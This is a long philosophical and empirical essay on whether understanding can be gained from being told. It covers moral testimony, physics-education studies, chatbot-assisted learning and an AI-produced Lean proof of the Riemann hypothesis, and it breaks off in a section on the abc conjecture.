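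The friend said only that p, and this has given Eleanor none of the six abilities. She can probably follow an explanation if somebody gives her one, but she could do that before the conversation. She has no explanation to put into her own words, or to offer when somebody asks why she has stopped eating meat. If she reads an article about how farmers keep pigs, she may not see how it relates to her friend's verdict. Eggs aren't meat, so she would have to ring her friend again to find out whether eating them is wrong too. She also can't tell whether her friend's objection covers a deer killed by a car, which is certainly meat, because eating it supports no farm.

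Suppose the friend adds the reason. Eleanor can immediately do the fifth thing on the list, which is to give the reason when asked, just as the boy can say "faulty wiring" when somebody asks about the fire. In a way she can also do the third, drawing the conclusion from the reason, though she may need her friend's assurance that suffering of this kind makes eating meat wrong. To explain it in her own words, she would have to see how the meat she eats is connected to the suffering of animals on farms. The fourth and sixth abilities, which concern similar cases, are the best test of whether she has seen the point. If she has, she will be able to say something about whether eating eggs is wrong without asking anyone.

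In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow, and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Croce retells Sliwa's example of Julie in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2019). Julie is honest and kind, and she reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right. When people ask her to explain herself, she may just shrug and say that it's the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks that Julie understands a great deal but can't articulate it. She adds that some moral philosophers reason well about equality but fail to notice sexism in front of them.

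Julie's case is a good reason to doubt that moral understanding requires explaining things in words. But it doesn't show that Eleanor understands, because Julie handles new cases well and Eleanor can't apply what she was told about meat to eggs.

### A third shopkeeper

Moral understanding is useful because Eleanor will eventually have to decide whether eating eggs is wrong too. Hills thinks it also affects how much credit people deserve for doing right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other because it is good for business. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He isn't selfish, but he doesn't act on the reasons that make the action right. Philosophers say that a right action done for the right reasons has moral worth, and Hills thinks the third shopkeeper's action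 lacks it.

She makes a similar claim about character. A virtuous person is a "moral compass" who responds to moral reasons directly, not through other people's judgements. Such a person will happily ask for advice and talk a problem through, since doing so exercises her understanding, but she will seldom just accept a verdict.

Julia Markovits disagrees about moral worth. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have good reason to take it, and if you take it for that reason, you seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this overlooks the difference between the doctor, who responds to evidence about the medicine, and the patient, who responds to the doctor. The two certainly differ in expertise, but Hills would need a further argument to show that the patient deserves less credit for a sensible decision.

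### Abilities and practice

Hills's account suggests an argument for pessimism that doesn't depend on how much effort the hearer makes. Understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and people acquire abilities by practice. It is hard, for example, to learn to swim by listening to an explanation. So one person can't give another understanding just by telling her things.

Hazlett, who leaves moral cases aside, answers that the abilities are effects of understanding, not parts of it. Understanding why the climate is changing enables someone to explain it and predict what various policies would do. If this is right, the argument fails, since it may be possible to pass on a state without separately passing on everything that follows from it. For example, people who know something can infer what obviously follows from it, and testimony passes on the knowledge without supplying that ability.

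It might seem that the order is sometimes reversed, because people often come to understand something by trying to explain it. Hazlett compares this to groping for the light switch in a dark hotel room. Once you find the switch, you know where it is, and from then on you can find it. Similarly, a person may come to understand something by explaining it, and only then have a settled ability to explain it.

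He also denies that all abilities come from practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test whether meat is done by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle at the base of the thumb. When the tip of the index finger touches the thumb, the muscle feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes it as firm as medium-rare meat, the ring finger gives medium, and the little finger well done. A cook who has heard this can use the test successfully the first time.

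If Eleanor still has nothing to say about eggs, she doesn't understand, whether the six abilities are parts of understanding or effects it reliably produces. But Hazlett's reply does show that she might gain understanding and the abilities together, in one conversation. Pépin's cook could already press things and compare how firm they felt, and only needed to hear how to combine the two, so this is another case of easy understanding. How much practice people need when they lack such a background is partly a question for experiments.

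In *Why You Cannot Make People Better by Telling them What is Good*, Hlobil gives a version of the argument that Hazlett's reply doesn't address. Suppose I tell you that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of set theory. You still can't derive the theorem from the axioms. You can only reason that the axioms are true, that if they are true then so is the theorem, and that the theorem is therefore true. You could already make inferences of this form before I spoke, and you accept the second premise on my word.

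Hlobil thinks that the same happens when people decide what to do. Suppose a man has promised to mow a neighbour's lawn but believes that only happiness ever gives anyone a reason to act. The neighbour, whose judgement he trusts, tells him that the promise is reason enough. He can now mow the lawn because he promised and because he has accepted that promises count, but not simply because he promised. Similarly, if Eleanor took her friend's reason entirely on trust, she would turn down the steak because animals suffer and because her friend says that their suffering settles the matter.

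Hlobil's argument holds whether abilities are parts of understanding or effects of it. But it applies only to hearers who can't already make the inference. The man with the lawn can't, because he has a theory that rules it out. Eleanor probably has no such theory. Like most people, she may already think it wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, and not know how farmers keep pigs.

### If the friend gives reasons

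As Croce describes Sliwa's view, the friend simply knows more than Eleanor does. In Croce's own example, Emily, an established scholar in ethics, tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter believes her and so knows why it is wrong. But Emily also knows what intellectual property is, how somebody can steal words, and how plagiarism differs from infringing copyright, so she can rule out many more mistaken explanations than he can. Sliwa thinks that understanding why plagiarism is wrong is having enough of this knowledge. If so, Emily can give Peter understanding by telling him enough.

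Croce objects that it is hard to say how much knowledge would be enough, and that Peter could believe everything Emily told him without seeing how any of it makes plagiarism wrong. The second objection is more serious, and the boy had the same problem. Croce still thinks Emily's words can give Peter easy understanding if he already has the ideas of stealing and of passing off another person's words, and can connect them.

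In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2019), Kenneth Boyd develops a similar idea. Sascha refuses to eat intelligent animals because he thinks their lives matter more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart, and he understands at once. In another of Boyd's cases, a small girl, Sarah, knows why she mustn't hit her sister but has never considered that her brother can be hurt too. When she hits him, her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong as hitting her sister.

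Boyd calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already thinks plays a significant part in explaining and justifying her new state of mind. In mainly deferential testimony, the explanation and justification come almost entirely from the speaker. If he is right, critics of moral testimony should object to deference, and only some moral testimony involves much of it.

One objection is that Audrey only supplied a fact about cuttlefish and Sascha did the moral reasoning himself. Boyd replies that Audrey also made a moral claim when she told Sascha he shouldn't eat them. He adds that the hearers continue to depend on the speakers. If Sarah stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, he says, she would give up the beliefs she had formed on her mother's word and lose her understanding too.

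This seems doubtful. Sarah has just made her brother cry. Once she sees that his pain matters as much as her sister's, she no longer needs her mother to tell her so. If Audrey turned out to know nothing about cuttlefish, Sascha would change his mind, but only about cuttlefish. He would still understand why it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, and he didn't learn that from her. Boyd describes well how Eleanor's friend could have helped her, by finding out what Eleanor already cares about and telling her the facts that connect it with meat. But each hearer in his examples either already understood the moral point or came to see it for themselves.

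Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, defend a more modest claim. They agree with Hills that testimony doesn't transfer understanding, but they think a person can learn a moral reason on someone's word and then act for that very reason. One of their examples is a worker who knows that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now. She doesn't grasp why it does, given everything that can be said on the other side, and she would have to ask again in a slightly different dispute. They hold that she can still strike out of solidarity.

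Tobias Steinig objects that a speaker who gives reasons is arguing or teaching, not testifying. Jones and Schroeter are surely right to reply that "solidarity is a reason to strike" is a claim like any other, and that a worker who believes it on somebody's authority has acquired that belief by testimony.

The man with the lawn is more of a problem for them. Like him, the worker acts partly on an assurance, in her case that solidarity matters here. Hlobil says that such an assurance doesn't stop someone from acting well if people can act well when motivated by the thought that what they are doing is right. Philosophers disagree about when they can, and he leaves the question open.

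### Feelings, and what to do about them

Laura Frances Callahan thinks that moral understanding also involves feeling and motivation. According to Sliwa's summary in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, Callahan holds that testimony may turn a hearer's thoughts in the right direction but leave her emotionally cut off from the reasons. Eleanor might believe that eating meat is wrong and be able to say why, yet feel nothing when a waiter brings someone a steak.

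Critics have replied that feelings can't fully explain what is odd about moral deference. Hlobil cites Andreas Mogensen's case of a moral guru who shapes his followers' emotions and desires as well as their beliefs. Deferring to him seems no better than ordinary deference, and if anything worse. The case counts against using feelings to explain why deference is troubling, but Callahan could still be right that someone who feels nothing doesn't fully understand.

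Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks that something other than motivation is missing from Hills's account. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price as high as he can. The manager knows that this would be wrong and can explain that he couldn't justify it to the people who need the medicine, but he doesn't see this as a reason not to do it. Dishaw compares him with a second manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then gives in to greed. The second manager's failing is purely one of motivation, while the first has failed to understand how the wrongness of an action bears on what to do.

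One reply is that a man who sees no reason to avoid doing wrong doesn't know what "wrong" means, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw answers that people can explain a fact without fully grasping everything in it. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people, Alice can understand why Zoe did so even if she doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors.

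If Dishaw is right, Eleanor could have all six of Hills's abilities and still lack some moral understanding. She could also have some moral understanding without those abilities. Dishaw describes Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone, who has to decide what to tell her family. Anna gives weight both to the wrongness of lying and to the worry the truth would cause, and then wrongly decides to lie. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she surely understands her situation to some extent. In the same way, if Eleanor already gave weight to animal suffering before she asked her friend, she understood something about eating meat, even if eating meat isn't wrong.

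Sliwa agrees that feelings matter but argues that testimony can change them. Her main example is Sara, who has left a consulting job to look after two toddlers. Sara is exhausted and irritable with her partner John, and she feels guilty about it because he works so hard. A friend remarks that Sara works all day too. Sara starts to think of her days as work. She notices who gets rest and who gets thanked, and instead of feeling guilty she feels that John takes her for granted. Sliwa calls the friend's remark hermeneutical advice, which helps people make sense of their situation. It gives them a new perspective, which is a set of dispositions to notice some things more than others and to respond to them with certain feelings. On this view, Eleanor did nothing wrong by deferring, but she settled for poor advice, because her friend only answered a yes-or-no question.

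### Transmission and propagation

Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, describes what good advisers do differently. She contrasts transmission, which gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, with propagation, in which the speaker leads the hearer to see the truth first-hand. In propagation, the speaker gives the hearer a reason to look into the matter, and the hearer's belief then rests on her own inquiry rather than on the speaker's word. According to Sliwa, Hills thinks people learn from metaphors and pictures by propagation. Her examples include the medallion Josiah Wedgwood produced for the campaign against slavery, which shows a kneeling man in chains.

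Eleanor's friend could have tried propagation. She might have asked what Eleanor would think of a neighbour who kept a dog in a crate too small for it to turn round in, and then taken her to see some pigs. Eleanor would have had to draw the conclusion herself, and she might have decided that her friend was wrong. A speaker who wants the hearer to judge the reasons has to accept that the hearer may judge them differently.

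Sliwa doubts that Sara's case was one of propagation. Sara responded as people do to testimony. She took up the new perspective because she trusted her friend's moral judgement, and she could have dismissed it by asking what somebody without children knew about the matter. The friend also presented herself as knowing how to make sense of Sara's situation, rather than just suggesting something for Sara to look into.

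Sara may well have taken the idea seriously because she trusted her friend, but she needn't still hold it for that reason. If the friend later admitted that she was only trying to cheer Sara up, Sara would still know who feeds the children and keeps track of the medical appointments, and she could judge for herself whether "work" is a fair description. In that respect her new outlook is first-hand. But Sliwa can make the good point that a misleading perspective can feel just as apt to the person who holds it, as when a woman makes sense of a sexual assault as "bad sex" and blames herself. Sara has no independent view of her own situation, so she may still be relying on her friend to have picked out what matters. Advice like this seems to involve both transmission and propagation, and the balance can shift as the hearer examines her situation for herself.

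### Whether Eleanor should have taken her friend's word

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people moral knowledge at best, and never understanding, but argues that relying on it could then be less than ideal without being bad in any way. People would not necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. If Eleanor refused to listen, she would lack the knowledge as well as the understanding. Hlobil makes a related point about actions. If somebody tells a lecturer that he ought to treat his students with respect, he ought to do so, even if he deserves little credit for acting on somebody's word.

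In 2009 Hills wrote that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing is "unacceptable". In 2013 she concluded, less strongly, that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares moral understanding to temperance. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops. Some people who aren't temperate should try to do the same, while others would only fail. Likewise, some people should practise making moral judgements, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing all but the most blatant cases. Jones thinks that when the women he knew called some men sexist and he couldn't see why, he should have taken their word for it.

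*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) goes further, arguing that moral deference is no more problematic than other kinds of deference. Most moral deference is very ordinary. For example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They stand to gain, so they don't trust their own judgement, and they ask a friend. More reflection wouldn't necessarily help, because they might talk themselves into the answer that suited them. A doctor who has to read a friend's X-ray might consult a colleague for the same reason.

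Sliwa thinks that some cases seem disturbing for other reasons. In one, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. Sam's serious fault is that he doesn't already know the answer. Given that he doesn't, ringing somebody is the best thing he can do, short of jumping in. In other cases, the person has a suspect motive for asking. If Eleanor were an anxious teenager who wanted to fit in with her friends, she would really be asking what they thought, not whether eating meat was wrong.

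If Eleanor sincerely wants the answer, Sliwa thinks the problem with taking her friend's word is that the question is controversial. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so a generally reliable friend may not be reliable about this, and another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who has bought a painting as a Monet and learns that experts disagree about whether it is genuine. The owner can't settle the question by simply believing one of them.

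This is a good reason to think that Eleanor shouldn't have taken her friend's word, and it isn't specific to morality. But Hills's earlier point is an objection to it. If disagreement among sensible people casts doubt on the friend's opinion, it also casts doubt on any opinion Eleanor reaches by herself, yet people feel that she should think about the question. Sliwa could answer that thinking would at least show Eleanor what the two sides disagree about.

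Suppose that everyone who has studied the question agrees that eating meat is wrong, and that Eleanor knows this. Taking her friend's word now seems quite reasonable, but she still can't say whether eating eggs is wrong. So although controversy can explain why it was a mistake for her to defer, it doesn't explain what she lacks, because she lacks it just as much without the controversy.

David Enoch argues that if you have good evidence that someone is a better judge than you, and a mistake would do serious harm or injustice to others, you owe it to them to follow that person's judgement. If animals count among those others, Eleanor may have a reason to stop eating meat while she is still making up her mind.

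Jones and Schroeter describe the harm people can do by insisting on seeing everything for themselves. In their example, a university committee is appointing a philosopher and has agreed that philosophical excellence is a central requirement. The philosophers on the committee are sure which candidate is best, but the Dean, who comes from another field, can't see it. He thinks he can't in good conscience support a judgement he doesn't share, and threatens to block the appointment. Jones and Schroeter sum up his attitude as "convince me, or you must be wrong". They think people often make the same mistake about moral questions, especially people whose position in society has taught them to trust themselves too much.

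The Dean has better grounds for deference than Eleanor. The Dean's question falls within the philosophers' expertise, and they seem to agree on the answer. Eleanor has one friend's opinion on a question that divides sensible people. She can still reasonably take that opinion seriously enough to skip the steak tonight. Her worst mistake was to treat the answer as the end of the matter. A junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about a shadow on an X-ray gets an answer for today's patient, and if she also asks how the colleague could tell, she may be able to read the next X-ray herself.

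## Students told how forces work

When a large truck and a small car collide head-on, they exert equal forces on each other. Under Newton's third law, whenever one thing pushes on another, the other pushes back just as hard. The car fares worse because it is lighter, so the same force changes its speed more. People who get this wrong usually think the truck exerts the greater force. A student can hear the law from a teacher, believe it, write it down correctly in an exam and still make this mistake.

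The question comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer introduced in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). The test requires no calculation. Students predict what will happen in everyday situations, or identify the forces at work, choosing between the Newtonian answer and wrong answers based on common sense. People who choose the truck are following what Hestenes and colleagues call the dominance principle, that in any conflict the bigger or more active party exerts the greater force. Galileo and even Newton held some of the beliefs behind the wrong answers, so choosing one isn't a sign of stupidity.

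Most physics professors at first think the questions are too trivial to reveal anything, then are shocked by how badly their own students do. At Arizona State University, more than a thousand students took the same introductory course from seven professors. Their average scores at the end, on this test or an earlier version of it, were nearly identical across professors and not much above 60%. According to Hestenes and colleagues, simply telling students about their misconceptions has very little effect.

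The test measures grasp reasonably well, because it calls for something like the abilities on Hills's list that concern similar cases. But when Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers, he found that they fairly often picked the right answer for the wrong reason, so a middling score probably overstates what a student understands.

### Whether they know the law

Hestenes interviewed 16 new graduate students in physics, and only two really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but didn't know that an object floats because the water presses harder on it from below than from above. These students seem to fit the pessimists' description of people who know a truth without understanding it.

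An optimist could answer that some of these students don't know the truth either. Beginners often use "force", "energy" and "power" interchangeably. A student who means something like "strength" by "force" doesn't believe Newton's third law when she recites it. Her case is no better evidence for pessimism than that of Malfatti's five-year-old, who didn't know what "faulty wiring" meant.

That is probably right about some beginners, but it is harder to believe of graduate students. Many people who choose the truck are better described as believing both the law and the dominance principle without noticing that the two conflict. Malfatti's pupil who couldn't see how anyone could put an absolute king on trial also held conflicting beliefs, but noticed the conflict and was puzzled by it.

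Three of the graduate students had this trouble with the third law, though they had presumably heard it many times. Hestenes asked each of them to draw the forces on two vehicles, one pushing the other, and then on the pair together. They finally saw that if one vehicle pushed harder than the other pushed back, the pair would speed up with nothing outside pushing it. All three could find and correct their own mistakes once his questions had directed their attention to them. Hestenes was practising what Hills calls propagation, and the interviews suggest that it can work where years of telling have not. However, he didn't test the students again later.

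### Lecture courses and interactive courses

Three students are too few to show much. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected scores from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor before and after the course. To compare classes that started at different levels, he divided the improvement each class had made by the most it could have made:

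normalised gain = (average score after − average score before) ÷ (100 − average score before)

Hestenes and colleagues reported, for example, that regular first-year physics students at Arizona high schools averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. They gained 21 of a possible 73 points, a normalised gain of about 0.29. An honours class taught by Malcolm Wells, who gave no lectures and relied on laboratory work and discussion, went from 42% to 78%, a normalised gain of 36 ÷ 58, or about 0.62.

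Hake classed 14 of the courses as traditional, meaning that they relied mainly on lectures, lab work that followed set instructions, and exams that students could pass by applying standard procedures. Their average gain was 0.23, and none of them reached 0.3. In the other 48, students spent a substantial part of their time on activities that gave them immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, and the average gain was 0.48. But seven of these 48 did no better than the traditional courses, and none reached 0.7.

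Hake got much of his data by asking for it at talks and on mailing lists, and he admits that this favours outstanding courses. But the difference also appears within single institutions. At Harvard, one traditional course had a gain of 0.27 and four interactive ones averaged 0.56. The more serious difficulty is that teachers of the interactive courses may simply have explained forces better. Many had studied how students misunderstand physics, and their courses often had new materials as well as new activities.

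Students in traditional physics courses also practise a great deal, mostly by putting numbers into equations, so this was not a comparison between telling and practising. If they still choose the truck, then practice alone isn't enough, and it matters what they practise. Because they practise, the lectures may not account for all of the 0.23 either. Hestenes and colleagues suggest that students at Arizona State may have achieved their modest gain on their own.

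The same paper describes a six-week workshop where experienced Arizona high-school teachers learned about the way Wells taught. They came away excited and used his method the following year, but their students did no better overall than before. Hestenes and colleagues concluded that the teachers had been so busy with the computers and laboratory activities that they missed what made the method effective. Swackhamer, who had spent most of a school year working beside Wells in his classroom, got far better results. He isn't a typical case, because he helped write the test, but it seems that teachers too can hear all about a method and fail to grasp it.

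*Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared traditional lecturing in undergraduate courses with teaching that included at least some active learning, such as solving problems in groups or answering questions in class. Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile. In the studies that reported failures, 33.8% of students failed or withdrew under lecturing and 21.8% under active learning.

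The benefit was larger on tests like the Force Concept Inventory than on exams written by the course's own teachers. We would expect this if activities mainly improve understanding, since students can often pass an ordinary exam without understanding much. The better-controlled studies showed about the same benefit as the others. But the teachers had all volunteered to try active learning, which could mean anything from a few quiz questions in a lecture to a course with no lectures at all. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, which combined studies of one well-defined method, reports a smaller benefit of 0.29 standard deviations but almost the same reduction in failures.

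### Learning more and feeling it less

To find out whether the activity itself makes a difference, researchers have to keep the explanation the same. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, came close to this with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly split the students in each course between two rooms for two classes. One room had a lecture on static equilibrium and the other had an active class on it, then the rooms swapped methods for a class on fluids.

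All the students got the same slides and the same handouts of sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, small groups tried each problem first, and the instructor then gave them the same solution. After each class, the students took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

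Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but rated how much they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. The researchers later interviewed 17 of them. Fifteen said the active class was disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for a sign that they were learning, and the effort of the active class for a sign that they weren't learning.

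Students don't always make this mistake. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a similar experiment in which medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, perhaps because they had more experience judging their own learning. Still, the Harvard result is a warning that an audience that leaves a clear talk feeling enlightened may have learned less than one that leaves annoyed.

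The active class also included telling. The instructor spent about half the time giving short explanations after each problem. While the groups worked, the instructor went round the room asking questions and offering help, so some students probably heard an explanation that fitted their own confusion, as the boy did when his father asked him what happens when a wire goes wrong. The experiment shows that people learn more from an explanation when they have first tried the problem with some help, but not how much of the benefit came from trying and how much from the help. Because the students took the test straight after class, we can't tell how long the advantage lasted.

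### Getting the answer from a chatbot

The Harvard students all saw the full solution in the end. Chatbots have since made it easy to study people who can get the answer without attempting the problem.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with roughly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some students practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers, and some without AI. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the ordinary chatbot improved students' performance by 48% while they had it, but on a later exam without it, these students did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints removed most of this harm but, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring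 for Business Education* (2026) points out, didn't clearly leave students better off than practising alone.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within about 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 adults first did three easy problems alone. Some then did eleven more with a chatbot that already had the solutions, while the others did them without one. Finally, everyone did three problems without help. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of these final problems, and the others solved 77%. Most of the difference came from people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%.

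People chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so those who asked for answers may just have been less interested in fractions. They had done about as well as everyone else on the first three problems, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also skipped more of the final problems. Since all of them could already do simple fractions, some may have lost motivation more than ability. The trial in Turkey is better evidence on how hints and answers differ, because the researchers decided who got which.

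Explanations from a chatbot can help students learn, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), and neither of the two studies above shows otherwise. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. Students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test without AI than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

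The students in this experiment used AI mostly to have concepts explained to them. The few who mainly had it write for them turned in good essays on the first day, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. As with the fractions, students chose how to use it. The short tests covered facts as well as mechanisms, so part of the gain may have been knowledge rather than understanding. But the essays required students to analyze how ideas were related, and a student who writes a better essay after a week, with nothing to look at, has probably understood more.

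These results are fairly easy to reconcile. A chatbot that gives a student the answer to 5/6 minus 1/3 has done the whole exercise, but a student who asks it how gene editing works still has to put the pieces together to write her essay.

### Students who trust the teacher

The experiments support a practical pessimism about telling. People often understand little of what they are told, especially when it conflicts with common sense, and well-designed exercises usually help. But the experiments don't support the claim that nobody ever understands something from an explanation. Students in the lecture courses improved somewhat, nearly all the successful courses included explanations, and a test average can't rule out that a few well-prepared students understood the third law as soon as they heard it.

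We also can't learn much from them about persuasion, because students in a physics class mostly accept the teacher's authority. Those who choose the truck aren't disputing Newton, and if the teacher reads out the right answer, they will mark themselves wrong. They have trouble grasping the idea, and more practice is a sensible remedy.

It is less clear whether exercises would help people who doubt the speaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, has called for homework exercises to teach his ideas, and the classroom evidence gives him some support. But a teacher can mark the truck question because physicists agree on the answer and can measure the forces. When the conclusion is in dispute, someone has to decide which answers count as right, and a student who gives the "wrong" one may have understood the argument and rejected a premise.

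## Mathematicians told that a theorem has been proved

Mathematicians can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's judgement, because a computer can check every step of a proof written out in enough detail. People who trust the check can then know the theorem is true without having any idea why.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians leave a lot out of the proofs they publish in journals. They write "by a standard argument" and rely on the reader to supply it. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software.

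Lean is one such program. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a core program called the kernel mechanically checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms.

Working out what a successful check shows still takes some care. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, November 2026) recommends several tests for code that an AI has written: whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

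The meaning of the statement matters because a slip in a definition could produce a theorem about all numbers of a certain kind when no such numbers exist. The theorem would then be true but worthless. Bugs are also a concern, since past ones have let people prove that 0 = 1.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and near a large number x about one number in ln(x) is prime. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from what this rule predicts by much more than the square root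 of n. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the prediction can be off by little more than a million.

Alpöge published no readable proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get one from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, so he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. He admitted that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

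The number theorist Michael Rubinstein had checked the code by the next day. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own kernel accepted everything, and so did a second, independently written kernel. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced it had "full confidence" in the proof.

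So mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. This is useful because many papers prove results by assuming the hypothesis, and those results are now theorems. But a number theorist who has only read the announcement can't explain why the primes behave as the hypothesis implies. She also can't say whether the same argument would work for related functions that the theorem doesn't cover, so she fails Hills's test of handling similar cases. Reading the code might not help her much. She could confirm that each line follows from earlier ones and still not see why the proof works.

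She is in some ways like the boy who heard that faulty wiring had burned down his house. But the boy's father understood why the house burned down, whereas it isn't clear that any person yet understands this proof. Alpöge's expertise guided the work for a long time, but he says he couldn't keep up with Claude near the end. Pessimists usually describe a speaker who has understanding but can't pass it on. In this case, knowledge spread around the world in a day or two without any human speaker needing to understand the proof first.

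Most people who know the result know it by testimony, from Alpöge, Rubinstein or a newspaper. Rubinstein has published his scripts, so a doubter with a big enough computer can repeat the check. A person still has to understand the statement of the theorem to see that the Lean version matches what Riemann meant, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof quickly, and Rubinstein was checking a shortened version within five days. Rubinstein has also been writing a readable account with the help of several AI models. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further claims without proving any of them outright.

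A readable proof is not necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models were reporting problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

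Two months before Alpöge's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), they accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding.

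The medallists say that in the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. In Hills's terms, this is propagation from one generation to the next. The medallists fear that nobody will be willing to do this work if there are too many results, and that AI's ideas will then never become part of mathematics as people practise it.

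In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

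This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that one person must be able to understand a whole proof. But the people who classified the finite simple groups each understood the part they worked on. Mathematicians have yet to do that work for the Riemann proof, and the medallists worry that they won't. Their case is stronger because learning that the hypothesis is true added less than one might think. In October, AI had already proved a weaker version, which Aaronson says has most of the same consequences for number theory. Much of what mathematicians still hoped to gain from a full proof was insight.

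Peter Scholze of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics was one of the 25. In June he had told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". He is also the best-known critic of a proof that most experts who have tried can't follow, though its author says he understands it perfectly well.

### The abc conjecture

The conjecture concerns the simplest of equations, a + b = c, where the three numbers are positive and have no common factor. List the primes that divide any of the three, and multiply them together, using each only once. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) gives these examples:

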